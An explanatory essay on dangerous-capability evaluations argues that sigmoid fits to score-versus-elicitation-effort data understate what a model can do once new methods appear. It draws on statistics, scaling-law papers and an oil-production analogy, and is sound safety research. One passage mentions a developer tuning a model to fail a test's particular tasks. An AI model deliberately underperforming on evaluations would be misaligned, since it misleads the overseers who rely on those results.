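# Why saturating curve fits miss jumps in AI capability from new elicitation techniques

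## Elicitation, effort curves and capability ceilings

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do. The score depends on both the model and how the testers run it. For example, a language model that fails to break into a practice computer network might succeed if the testers wrote a better prompt, let it run commands and read the output, let it work ten times as long, or trained it briefly on similar tasks. Drawing out what a model can do in these ways is called *elicitation*. It can also involve building a *scaffold*, the program around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns.

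More elicitation effort usually raises a model's score, but each increase in effort tends to add less than the last. Evaluators therefore often plot score against effort, fit a curve that levels off, and treat that level as the model's ceiling. But the curve only describes how the score changes with effort under one elicitation method. When somebody finds a better method, the same model can score well above the estimated ceiling.

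### Why the most a model could do matters

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence (having a capability) from performance (showing it). Tests measure only performance. A success is good evidence of competence, unless the model got lucky or had already seen the answer. A failure could mean that the model lacked the capability or that the testers did not elicit it.

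Developers of the most capable models have tied release decisions to this question. According to the Frontier Model Forum's industry report *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a developer usually names in advance the capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards, tests new models for them, and uses the results to decide on safeguards and release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI commits to sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches either threshold, and also during development if the model reaches Critical.

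Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026), but the company still applied the framework's thresholds to its model GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, and it had delayed parts of the model's development and release (*Path to Astra*, 2026). It released Astra two days later with stronger protections (*Safety overview*, 2026). OpenAI took the August measures while testing was still under way, based on what Astra might be able to do.

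A claim that a model stays below a threshold asserts an upper bound on its capability, but tests supply lower bounds. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, gives several reasons in its elicitation guidelines to measure what a model could do with plausible improvements. Thieves could fine-tune stolen weights, and anyone could fine-tune openly released ones. Users of a widely deployed model will try many prompts and tools, and it is hard to put a limit on what the cleverest users will find. Active elicitation also makes it harder for a developer to game a test by tuning a model to fail the particular tasks in it.

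OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in use and misuse. The EU's AI Code of Practice, as summarized in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and to match it to the abilities of potential misusers. Neither approach establishes an upper bound on a model's capabilities. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

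Under METR's procedure for handling failures, testers should fix spurious ones, such as when a bug cuts off the task instructions or the model submits an unchecked answer with plenty of its allowance unused. METR calls other failures "real" because they have no obvious fix. But a real failure may come from a limit of the model or from scaffolding that is not yet good enough, and a tester who sees only the failure often cannot tell which. METR presents its categories as reasoned guesses that it had not confirmed by experiment.

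### Methods, effort and the sigmoid

A *method* is a fixed way of eliciting performance in which only the amount of effort varies. *Effort* is the amount of resources testers use under that method, measured in tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), attempts, staff hours or training compute. Letting a model write 10 million tokens instead of 1 million in the same scaffold increases effort under the same method. Giving the model a program that runs its code and reports the errors adds a *technique*, which makes it a new method. The *returns curve* $f_m(e)$ is the score under method $m$ as a function of effort $e$. A *plateau* is a range of effort over which the measured score hardly rises.

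A common choice for the fitted curve is a sigmoid. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used one for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Their effort variable was training compute. With general effort $e$ in its place, the formula is

$$f(e) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (e_{\text{mid}}/e)^B}$$

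$R_0$ is the score at negligible effort, and $A$ is the *ceiling*, or asymptote, which the curve approaches as effort grows without limit. At $e_{\text{mid}}$ the score has risen by half of its total gain, $A - R_0$. The exponent $B$ sets the steepness. Reaching 90% of the gain takes $9^{1/B}$ times as much effort as $e_{\text{mid}}$, which is nine times when $B = 1$ and 81 times when $B = 0.5$. On a plot with a logarithmic effort axis, the curve is S-shaped and steepest at $e_{\text{mid}}$, its *inflection point*.

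Khatri and colleagues preferred this form to a power law because it gave more stable fits, and it suits a score that cannot exceed 100%. They state the equation for a fixed model and fixed training data, but the training recipe has to stay fixed too, since they found that different recipes approach different ceilings. We therefore write the ceiling as $A_m$, with the same subscript as the curve, because it depends on the method as well as the model. The ceiling can also be hard to observe. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning runs typically plateau only at a late stage, which most runs with limited compute never reach.

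### The envelope

What a release decision needs is closer to the *envelope*, the best score over all available methods at each level of effort:

$$F(e) = \max_{m} f_m(e)$$

Two invented curves illustrate how a plateau can differ from the envelope. Both start from zero and have $B = 1$. Method 1 is a simple loop of prompting and retrying, with a ceiling of 40% and a midpoint of 50,000 tokens. Method 2 is an elaborate scaffold that uses many tokens on exploration before it achieves much, with a ceiling of 80% and a midpoint of 5 million tokens.

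| Effort (tokens) | Method 1 | Method 2 | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6.7% | 0.2% | 6.7% |
| 100,000 | 26.7% | 1.6% | 26.7% |
| 1 million | 38.1% | 13.3% | 38.1% |
| 10 million | 39.8% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| 100 million | 40.0% | 76.2% | 76.2% |

A tester who runs only Method 1, up to 10 million tokens, sees the score rise by less than two points over the last tenfold increase. A saturating fit to those data would give a ceiling close to 40%, which is correct for Method 1. But the envelope at the same effort is at 53% and still rising. The two methods' curves cross at 4.9 million tokens, so a tester who compared them in a small trial at 1 million would have seen Method 1 score 38% and the other method 13%, and would have dropped the method that does better at higher effort.

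The envelope $F(e)$ is the maximum of the returns curves $f_m(e)$ over all methods $m$, so each curve, including its plateau, gives only a lower bound on $F(e)$. An upper bound would require knowing every method, and people keep inventing new ones. A *regime change* is a move to a method whose curve has a different ceiling or shape.

In *Interaction Scaling*, Li and Shi (2026) gave an unchanged model, Claude Sonnet 4, 15 hard programming tasks under several strategies at matched token budgets. One strategy drew many independent attempts and used the true tests to pick the best, so poor selection cannot explain its failures. It levelled off at 86.7%. Another strategy ran each program against the tests, turned the failures into a list of defects, and let the model revise. It reached 100% in all three repetitions. Li and Shi argue that resampling can only select among programs the model would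 have written anyway, whereas a failed test supplies information that was in neither the weights nor the prompt.

The gap is small in absolute terms, since 86.7% is 13 of the 15 tasks. The revising strategy also got its feedback from the same tests that produced the score, and many users have no such tests. But an attacker often has something similar, because a working break-in is easy to recognise.

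If testers estimate an envelope by trying many methods and reporting the highest of several noisy scores, they will tend to overestimate it, because the highest score is likely to have benefited from luck. METR's procedure guards against this by having testers refine their methods on one set of tasks and take the score on another.

### New techniques, further training and new models

Benchmark records can rise after a plateau because someone applies a new technique to a model's unchanged weights (the numbers, set in training, that make up the model), trains the same model further, or builds a new one. Some of these changes have no bearing on a model that someone has already assessed.

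*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) surveys ways to improve a model after its initial training and sorts them into five types: tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among candidate solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. Prompting and scaffolding don't change the model's weights, but they can make it much more expensive to run. One search-based scaffold increased the running cost about a hundredfold. Fine-tuning a model to use a web browser, or on cleaner data, does change the weights and typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training.

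To compare such different improvements, Davidson and colleagues defined the *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement from a technique. If a model using a technique performs as well as one trained with five times the compute without it, the gain is 5. Most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain above 5 on at least one benchmark. They based their estimates on other groups' published results and were not highly confident in any single one. A gain on one benchmark also may not carry over to others.

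New techniques and further training can raise the capabilities of a model that has already been assessed, and Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer to allow for this. A new model has different weights and its own returns curves, and its developer can test it before release. Evidence that the old model's plateau was misleading therefore has to come from the old model, not from a jump in benchmark scores when the next generation comes out.

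OpenAI uses similar criteria to decide what to test. Its framework applies to each new frontier model, to incremental updates that bring unexpectedly large gains, and to significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, such as enabling fine-tuning or releasing the weights.

Access determines who can use the headroom. Anyone who can send prompts to a model can try a new scaffold on it, but further training requires either the weights or a fine-tuning service. The line between further training and a new model is somewhat blurred, since a developer can put an old model through a long reinforcement learning run and release the result under a new name. A workable criterion is to count training toward the assessed model's headroom if someone with access to the model could do it for a small fraction of what the model cost to build.

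### Measuring a returns curve

To draw a returns curve over tokens, testers do not need separate runs at every budget. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, built theirs from single batches of long runs. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They set a large *token budget*, the cap on the tokens a model may use in one attempt at a task, and noted the point at which each attempt first succeeded. For pass-or-fail tasks the curve is

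$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \, \mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \leq t)$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if attempt $i$ ever succeeds and 0 if it does not, $\kappa_i$ is the number of tokens it had used when it first succeeded, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 once $t$ has reached that number. $S(t)$ is thus the share of attempts solved within $t$ tokens. One batch with a cap of 10 million tokens gives the whole curve below 10 million.

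A curve built this way can never fall, because each attempt's score is that of its best answer so far. In the main experiment, a model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer in runs without feedback, solve rates dropped on most benchmarks. The curve therefore shows how well a model serves a user who can recognise a right answer, which fits a hacker testing an exploit better than a patient reading medical advice.

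If the curve is still rising at the cap, the final score is a lower bound even for that one method, as AISI points out in *More compute, more capability*. To judge whether a curve has flattened, McFadyen and colleagues compute its slope over the last doubling of tokens:

$$g_{\text{cap}} = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

Here $y$ is the score in percentage points, and the division converts the gain from one doubling into a rate per tenfold increase. They call growth weak when $g_{\text{cap}}$ is below 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. Since $\log_{10} 2$ is about 0.30, this is a gain of less than 0.3 points in the final doubling.

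Flat and rising curves are hard to tell apart with the number of attempts available, and the formula does not account for sampling error. With 100 pass-or-fail tasks and five attempts at each, one success in the final doubling gives a slope of 0.66 and two give 1.33, so two late successes in 500 attempts are enough to change a curve from flat to rising. On the 12 problems that McFadyen and colleagues used from FrontierMath, a benchmark of expert-level mathematics, a single late success in 60 attempts gives a slope of 5.5.

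A sigmoid is also flat at both ends. In the invented example, Method 1 has a slope of 0.65 at 10 million tokens and counts as flat. Method 2, tested with a cap of 10,000 tokens, has a slope of 0.26 and also counts as flat, although it scores only 0.2% and nearly all of its rise is still to come. McFadyen and colleagues saw something similar on The Last Ones, a simulated network attack in 32 steps. The oldest and newest models tested there both levelled off, probably for opposite reasons. The older one seemed unable to get far, while the newer one had completed most of the steps.

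Time limits, caps on the number of turns and poor handling of long transcripts can also flatten a curve. McFadyen and colleagues ask readers to treat weak growth as a property of their protocol, because other scaffolds or tools might produce larger gains. In the notation above, $g_{\text{cap}}$ is the slope of one $f_m$.

Testers can also compare that slope with the gain from using the same tokens another way. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) does this for AI agents given between 100,000 and 100 million tokens, with scores in Elo points, a rating scale from chess. On the paper's scale, independent sampling gains 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. The agents' slopes rise to a peak and then decline. Once an agent's slope drops below 400, extra tokens raise the score more in separate parallel sessions than in one longer session, even though the longer session's score is still rising.

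## Why early data do not fix the ceiling of a single method

Estimating where a single method's returns curve will level off is easier than estimating the envelope, because new techniques cannot change the answer. It is still hard, because the early part of a sigmoid provides a lot of information about how fast the curve is rising but very little about where it will level off.

In *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021), Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues analysed the problem for quantities that grow over time, such as the number of people who have caught a disease. Their analysis also applies to returns curves, because the sigmoid that Khatri and colleagues used is an ordinary logistic curve in the logarithm of effort if $R_0$ is zero. In that curve, $\ln e$ replaces time, the steepness $B$ replaces the growth rate, and the ceiling $A$ replaces the final level.

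### Different ceilings, identical data

Sandberg and colleagues write growth as

$$y'(t) = k \cdot H(y) \cdot y$$

Here $y$ is the current level, $y'$ is its rate of increase, and $k$ is the initial growth rate. $H$ is the *damping term*, which equals 1 when $y$ is zero and falls to 0 as $y$ reaches the ceiling $L$. While $H$ is close to 1, growth is exponential. For the logistic curve, $H(y) = 1 - y/L$, so damping sets in gradually from the start.

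Real processes need not behave like this. Sandberg and colleagues give the example $H(y) = \min(1,\ 2 - 2y/L)$, where damping is absent until $y$ reaches $L/2$. Below that point the equation is $y' = ky$, which does not contain $L$. All ceilings more than twice the current level therefore produce the same data, and we could not distinguish them even with infinitely many noise-free measurements.

The table applies this damping term to three invented methods. Each has $k = 1$ on the logarithmic effort scale, so its score at first grows in proportion to effort.

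| Effort (tokens) | Ceiling 20% | Ceiling 40% | Ceiling 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 200,000 | 16.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 million | 19.8% | 38.5% | 69.0% |
| 10 million | 20.0% | 40.0% | 79.9% |

A tester who stopped at 100,000 tokens would have no way of telling which of the three methods this was.

Damping can start late when a population contains distinct groups. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two outbreaks in which 10% of people differed from the other 90% in immunity and incubation period. The groups had quite different values for these traits in the two outbreaks, but the case counts matched for 18 days before diverging sharply.

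A benchmark with easy and hard tasks can do the same. Take the simplest method, repeated independent attempts. If the model solves task $i$ with probability $p_i$ per attempt, the expected share of $N$ tasks solved within $n$ attempts is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[1 - (1 - p_i)^n\right]$$

The ceiling is the share of tasks for which $p_i$ is above zero. A task with $p_i = 1/10{,}000$ has a 99% chance of producing no success in 100 attempts, so after 100 attempts it usually can't be told apart from an impossible task. But 30,000 attempts would solve about 95% of such tasks. So 100 attempts don't determine the ceiling, even though the form of the curve is known exactly here. The two tasks that resampling never solved in Li and Shi's experiment could be impossible, or they could have a very small $p_i$.

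### Where the information about the ceiling lies

Three exact values are enough to determine a logistic curve, but the scores used to fit one are noisy. Sharp, Browning and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry*, distinguish two kinds of identifiability. A parameter is structurally identifiable if unlimited perfect data would determine it, and practically identifiable if the available data determine it with useful precision. The ceiling of a logistic curve is structurally identifiable but often not practically identifiable.

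Dividing the logistic growth equation by $y$ shows why:

$$\frac{y'}{y} = k\left(1 - \frac{y}{L}\right)$$

The relative growth rate falls linearly as $y$ rises and reaches zero at $y = L$, so estimating the ceiling means extending that line to zero from the part the data cover. At a score of 5%, relative growth is 12.5% below $k$ if the ceiling is 40%, and 6.25% below if it is 80%. The tester has to detect that difference in noisy scores without knowing $k$, and a slightly higher $k$ with a low ceiling fits about as well as a slightly lower $k$ with a high one. Theodore Modis, a forecasting consultant, reported the same trade-off in a 1992 book excerpted in *S-curves (Theodore Modis)* (2021).

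*Fisher information* measures how precisely data can pin down a parameter. If the noise is the same at every point, each observation contributes in proportion to the square of its sensitivity, meaning how much the curve at that point moves when the parameter changes. Sharp and colleagues derive the sensitivities for a logistic curve with a fixed starting level. Their expression for the ceiling simplifies to

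$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial L} = \left(\frac{y}{L}\right)^2 \left(1 - e^{-kt}\right)$$

The last factor is close to 1 once the curve has grown well beyond its starting level. Sensitivity to $L$ is then about 0.01 at a tenth of the ceiling, 0.25 at half and 0.81 at nine tenths. Information scales with the square of sensitivity, so one observation at half the ceiling is as informative about $L$ as 625 observations at a tenth of it, even for a tester who already knows the growth rate. The sensitivity to $k$ is $t\,y\,(1 - y/L)$, which approaches zero as the curve levels off. The data therefore shift from informing $k$ to informing $L$ as the curve rises. Sandberg and colleagues cite a study by Daly and colleagues that found the same shift around the inflection point.

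Pass-or-fail scores are less noisy near zero, which narrows the gap somewhat. But for a ceiling of 40%, one observation at a score of 20% still gives as much information about the ceiling as 150 at a score of 4%. On a logistic curve with $B = 1$, reaching 20% takes nine times as much effort as reaching 4%. A tester who wants to know the ceiling should therefore use the budget for a few long runs rather than many repeats of short ones.

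Sharp and colleagues saw the effect of when observations are made in simulated data based on coral reef regrowth. Thirty observations split between an early and a middle date gave a far wider confidence region for growth rate and ceiling than 30 observations that included a late date. They note that the earliest points may have given no information about the ceiling.

### Why early estimates tend to come out low

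Sandberg and colleagues also tested how well a fit recovers a ceiling from early data. Their true curve was a logistic with $k = 1$, a ceiling of $L = 1$ and an inflection at $t = 0$. They sampled it at five equally spaced times from $t = -5$ to $t = -1$ and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, which is larger than the curve's true value at the first three points. They estimated the parameters by Bayesian updating, with a uniform prior on $L$ from 0 to 2.

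Over 500 repetitions, the mean estimate of $L$ was 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.14. When they supplied the true value of $k$, the mean was 1.04, with a standard deviation of 0.19. They conclude that knowing the growth rate gives better estimates. It removed most of the bias, but if the standard deviations describe the spread across repetitions, as they seem to, the typical error hardly changed, going from about 0.18 without $k$ to 0.19 with it.

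The test conditions were also favorable, because the prior for $L$ had a mean of 1, the correct value. A program that ignored the data and returned the prior mean would have been correct every time. Sandberg and colleagues add that the uncertainty in any single trial is far larger than it appears from these averages.

Before the inflection, estimates of the ceiling $L$ tend to drift towards twice the current level $y$. Sandberg and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of any other scale in the data. If a forecaster knows only that $L$ exceeds $y$, a standard prior for an unknown scale gives a probability of $y/x$ that $L$ exceeds any higher value $x$, so the median of $L$ is $2y$. The logistic shape also favours this estimate because its inflection is at $L/2$. A fit that puts the inflection at the latest observation therefore puts the ceiling at twice the latest score.

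Fits often put the inflection near the latest observation. An inflection well before that would have shown up as a slowdown, so the data rule it out, but a few low scores at the end can look like the start of one. When Sandberg and colleagues fitted logistic curves to a simulated contagion at successive dates, the estimated inflection stayed close to the date of each forecast until the real one arrived. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection, so a tester in the same position would estimate a ceiling of about 30% when the score was 15%, and of about 50% when it had reached 25%. If the estimate keeps rising like this each time the budget grows, the curve has probably not reached its inflection.

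In his section of the survey article *Forecasting* (2020), Modis claims more broadly that whatever program a forecaster uses, the fitted curve will flatten as early and as low as the constraints of the procedure allow, and that noisier data make this worse. To compensate, he runs several fits with different weights on the data points and favours the one with the highest ceiling, which usually comes from weighting recent points most heavily. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), he reports that his forecast for American Nobel laureates was 18% too low after ten years, despite this correction. He put that down to bad luck, since the error was within the range he expected.

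Modis bases the claim on experience, at least 15,000 fits by his own count, and offers no proof that every fit must underestimate the ceiling. A fit can overestimate it if the last few scores happen to be high, because an exponential may then fit as well as any sigmoid, and the estimated ceiling rises to whatever limit the program sets. Sandberg and colleagues describe sigmoid forecasts of the final level as biased and "wildly uncertain". One of their examples is a July 2020 paper that predicted 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide, less than a tenth of the number recorded by the time they wrote. Later waves and policy failures contributed to that miss, so the error was not purely statistical.

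### How much of the curve is enough

The best quantitative case for fitting sigmoids anyway comes from a simulation study. Alain Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, made about 35,000 fits to artificial data. They varied the share of the curve that the data covered and the noise on each point, and they tabulated the resulting uncertainty in the ceiling. Their rule of thumb is that data covering at least half of the curve, with better than 10% precision per point, put the ceiling within 20% of its true value with 90% confidence. (In 2007, Modis gave 95% for almost the same case.)

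Modis (2024), in *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics*, quotes uncertainties for other shares of the curve.

| Share of curve observed | Uncertainty in the ceiling | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | ±30% | 95% |
| 50% | ±20% | 90% |
| 70% | ±14% | 90% |
| 85% | ±2.8% | 95% |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the 50% row is the general rule and the others come from particular series on world energy use and US oil production, each with its own noise. They still show that a fit can be useful once the data are past the inflection. At the halfway point, a fitted ceiling of 40% would have a range of about 32% to 48%, which is often narrow enough to decide whether a larger budget is justified.

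Evaluators will rarely do as well as the table suggests, because they need to know what share of the curve they have observed and can only estimate that from the fitted curve. Suppose the latest score is 20% and the fitted ceiling is 25%. The data then appear to cover 80% of the curve, and the table gives a small uncertainty. If the true ceiling is 80%, the data cover only a quarter of the curve. Underestimating the ceiling therefore also makes the error bars too narrow.

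Ten per cent precision is also hard to reach on a pass-or-fail test. If it means a standard error of a tenth of the score, testers need 400 independent attempts when the score is 20% and 1,900 when it is 5%. And when testers build the whole curve from one batch of long runs, as McFadyen and colleagues did, the points on it are not independent, because an attempt that succeeds early raises the score at every later budget.

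### Known forms and known bounds

Debecker and Modis fitted logistic curves to data they had generated from logistic curves, so their tables exclude any error from choosing the wrong form. Sandberg and colleagues show that this error can be large even when the data reach the inflection. They plot four curves that are identical up to an inflection at 0.5 and then slow at different rates. The slopes they give imply ceilings of 1, 0.83, 0.75 and 0.67, but a logistic fit to the shared part would return 1 for all four, with what they call "spurious certainty". A close fit to the data so far is little help in choosing between forms. Sandberg and colleagues quote the forecasting researchers Meade and Islam, who warned of this in 1998 after trying to identify known curves from simulated data.

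If growth speeds up and slows down symmetrically, the ceiling is twice the level at the inflection. A forecaster with independent reason to expect this symmetry can estimate the ceiling well from data that extend past the inflection. The choice of curve matters less as growth levels off, because less of the curve is left to extrapolate. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* includes a logistic fit to data generated by a more complex model of tumour growth. The fitted growth rate was 21% too high, but the fitted maximum radius was 316 micrometres, close to the true value of about 320.

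Independent knowledge of the ceiling also helps. A disease cannot infect more people than the population contains. For an idealised epidemic, theory gives a tighter figure, the share $1 - 1/\mathcal{R}_0$ of the population at which infections reach herd immunity, where $\mathcal{R}_0$ is the number of people each case infects at the start. One rule of thumb is that predictions become reliable once $y$ passes a third of the ceiling $L$. Sandberg and colleagues would trust this rule only where the forecaster knows $L$ from independent evidence, because the COVID-19 study that proposed it had badly underestimated $L$.

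Test scores cannot exceed 100%, but this limit comes from the scoring scale and is not the method's ceiling $A_m$. The limit rules out an impossible fitted ceiling such as 300%, but does little else to narrow the estimate. If a method now scores 20%, its ceiling could be anywhere between 20% and 100%. Evaluators have no formula for calculating $A_m$ comparable to the one for herd immunity.

A fit with its ceiling fixed at 100% can greatly overestimate scores at higher token counts, whereas the usual error is an underestimate. Method 1 in the earlier example scores 6.7% at 10,000 tokens and 26.7% at 100,000. A sigmoid with a 100% ceiling can pass exactly through both points, but it predicts 90% at 10 million tokens, where the method actually scores 39.8%.

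## Why data from one method say little about the next method

Suppose a tester runs one method far past its inflection point and measures its ceiling $A_1$ to within a point. To estimate the envelope from $A_1$, the tester still has to assume something about all the other methods, and usually can't check that assumption with scores from method 1.

### A forecast with a condition attached

A saturating fit supports a conditional forecast: if everyone keeps using method 1, the score will approach $A_1$. Let $D_1$ be the scores collected under method 1, and let $\tau$ be a score that would call for extra safeguards. Let $q$ be the probability, given those scores, that someone finds a better method while the decision is in force, and let $A_2$ be that method's ceiling. The probability that the model's best ceiling over the period, $A^*$, exceeds $\tau$ is

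$$P(A^* > \tau \mid D_1) = (1-q)\,P(A_1 > \tau \mid D_1) + q\,P(A_2 > \tau \mid D_1)$$

Suppose the fitted ceiling is 0.42, with a standard error of 0.02, and the threshold is 0.50. The threshold is four standard errors above the fit, so the probability that $A_1$ exceeds it is about 3 in 100,000. If $q$ is 25% and the better method would reach 0.70, the probability that $A^*$ exceeds the threshold is 25%. Almost all of this risk comes from the $A_2$ term, which the fit does not estimate.

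A tester can still use the conditional forecast to decide whether to pay for longer runs with the same method. The forecast may even be enough for a release decision if users can only reach the model through one fixed scaffold, but not if they can write their own prompts and scaffolds or if someone might steal the weights.

### Two worlds with the same data

More scores from method 1 don't help us estimate $q$, even if they form a long, flat plateau. Imagine two worlds, one where nobody ever improves on method 1 and one where, a year after the test, somebody finds a method that takes the same model to 0.70. The model, the tasks and method 1 are the same in both worlds, so any particular set of scores under method 1 is equally likely in both.

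Bayes' rule gives the odds between the two worlds after the test:

$$\frac{P(\text{found} \mid D_1)}{P(\text{not found} \mid D_1)} = \frac{P(D_1 \mid \text{found})}{P(D_1 \mid \text{not found})} \times \frac{P(\text{found})}{P(\text{not found})}$$

The first ratio on the right is the *Bayes factor*, which measures how strongly the data favour one hypothesis over the other. Here it equals 1, so the test leaves the odds unchanged. A tester who began at 25% should still be at 25% after 600 or 60,000 attempts. The plateau is good evidence that more effort under method 1 won't help, but it would be equally long and flat whether or not method 2 turns up. An estimate of $q$ has to come from other evidence, such as how often useful techniques have arrived in the past.

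The scores from method 1 do limit how much a new method could add. If method 1 levels off at 97%, another method can add at most three points on that test, compared with 58 points if it levels off at 42%.

### More data, the same miss

Suppose the fitted ceiling is 0.42 and a later method reaches 0.70. If the tester estimates the ceiling from independent pass-or-fail attempts on the plateau, about 600 attempts give a standard error of 0.02, and about 61,000 give 0.002.

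| Attempts on the plateau | Standard error | 95% interval | Miss, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.02 | 0.38 to 0.46 | 14 |
| 61,000 | 0.002 | 0.416 to 0.424 | 140 |

The miss is 28 points in both rows. A hundred times as much data only made the tester more confident in the wrong number. Bad luck can't explain the miss, because the probability of a normally distributed error of at least 14 standard errors in one direction is below $10^{-44}$.

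A 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments, provided the underlying model is correct. Here the true value is $A_1$, and the interval may well capture it at that rate. The interval accounts for error in the parameters of one curve, but not for a switch to another curve. If there is a 25% chance of a new method that reaches 0.70, the interval contains the eventual best ceiling only about 71% of the time ($0.75 \times 0.95$), and more attempts under method 1 don't change that figure. An interval with 95% coverage of the best ceiling would have to stretch from about 0.4 to at least 0.70.

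### Why a more flexible curve does not help

One might blame the sigmoid, which levels off once and never rises again, and fit something more flexible instead. The best-known candidate comes from Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*. Their curve joins several power laws end to end, with a smooth transition, or *break*, between each pair:

$$y = a + b x^{-c_0} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left(1 + (x/d_i)^{1/f_i}\right)^{-c_i f_i}$$

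Here $y$ is usually an error rate, so lower is better, and $x$ is the quantity being scaled up, such as training data or compute. The constant $a$ is the limit that $y$ approaches, $b$ sets the overall level, and $c_0$ sets the initial slope. Break $i$ happens at $x = d_i$ and changes the slope by $c_i$. A smaller $f_i$ makes the break sharper.

With enough breaks, this formula can fit any smooth curve, and it also extrapolates well. Caballero and colleagues compared it with four simpler formulas on a set of published scaling results. It had the lowest extrapolation error on 69% of the image-classification tasks and 75% of the language tasks, while no other formula was best on more than 14% of either group.

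But Caballero and colleagues also looked for the point at which the formula stops working. They trained a small neural network to add four-digit numbers, using training sets of different sizes, and averaged more than 1,000 training runs at each size. The error began to fall much faster at around 415 training examples. The formula predicted the rest of the curve only when the fitted points included training sets of at least 720 examples, well past the break. They then repeated the test on a noiseless simulation of the same curve, equivalent to averaging unlimited training runs, and still needed points up to about 415 examples to predict the rest.

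"Broken Neural Scaling Laws" concludes that no existing method can extrapolate past a sufficiently sharp break that lies far enough beyond the largest fitted point. In the paper's formula, a break with $c = 1$ and $f = 0.1$ halves the part of the error above $a$ at twice the break point, but lowers it by only 0.01% at half the break point. If $a$ is zero and the error rate at half the break point is 50%, a tester would need about 100 million pass-or-fail attempts to get a standard error as small as the effect.

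Fitting more breaks doesn't solve this. Caballero and colleagues suggest choosing the number of breaks by holding out the few largest available points and checking which number of breaks gives the best predictions for them. This procedure can't favour a break that lies beyond all the points. A forecaster could add one anyway, but would have to guess its position, size and sharpness.

A new elicitation technique is even harder to predict than a break in a single curve. A tester who keeps increasing $x$ will eventually reach the break, but increasing the token budget under method 1 never produces measurements of method 2.

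Later work on scaling curves has the same limitation. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the formula to several inputs at once, such as model size, training steps and data. They again found that the formula can extrapolate past a break only if the fitted points lie close enough to it. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) does not use a fixed formula, but its review of earlier work still describes reliably predicting performance on practical tasks as a challenge.

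A Bayesian version might do better, because it could assign probability to breaks that haven't happened yet. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, trained a neural network to continue a partial curve and report its uncertainty, using large numbers of artificial curves, many of them with breaks. These curves include flat stretches both before and after the main improvement.

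However, when a training curve was improving, Lee and colleagues only trained the network to continue it from somewhere in its final segment, so none of its training examples was an improving curve with another break still to come. They did this deliberately, reasoning that such breaks are too hard to predict because "almost anything could happen", and that allowing for them would produce excessive uncertainty and poor predictions. This is sensible if the aim is a low average error, but the intervals then leave out the possibility of another break, which is the event that matters for a release decision.

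They treated curves with rising error differently. In other neural networks, rising error usually comes down again, so they trained the network to expect a turn. The information about the future break came from other curves, not the one they were extrapolating.

### Oil production in the United States

US oil production is a useful example from outside AI because the data are unusually good and the new technique is easy to identify. Modis fitted a logistic curve to cumulative production, using monthly figures since 1920. Production closely followed the fit until about 2008, when the curve was 80% complete. In the previous section's terms, this is an easy case because the data extend far past the inflection point and have little noise.

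Then oil production by hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, grew rapidly. Fracking forces fluid into rock at high pressure to release oil that ordinary wells cannot extract. Modis called it a "mutation". He estimated that fracking produced 2,557 million of the 4,257 million barrels in 2018, or 60%.

Conventional production, meanwhile, stayed close to its own curve, apart from a temporary bump between 2012 and 2017. When Modis fitted it separately, with data up to early 2018, he put the uncertainty in its ceiling at only ±2.8%. The logistic had described the old method well and had still failed badly as a forecast of total production. (Production from the two methods adds up, whereas an envelope takes the better of two scores, but the forecaster's problem in 2008 was the same.)

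Modis then fitted a second logistic to fracking alone. He estimated that this curve was 30% complete, with an uncertainty of ±30% in the ceiling, and that production would peak in early 2021. He added the two curves and forecast production of 2,900 million barrels for 2025, about a third less than in 2018.

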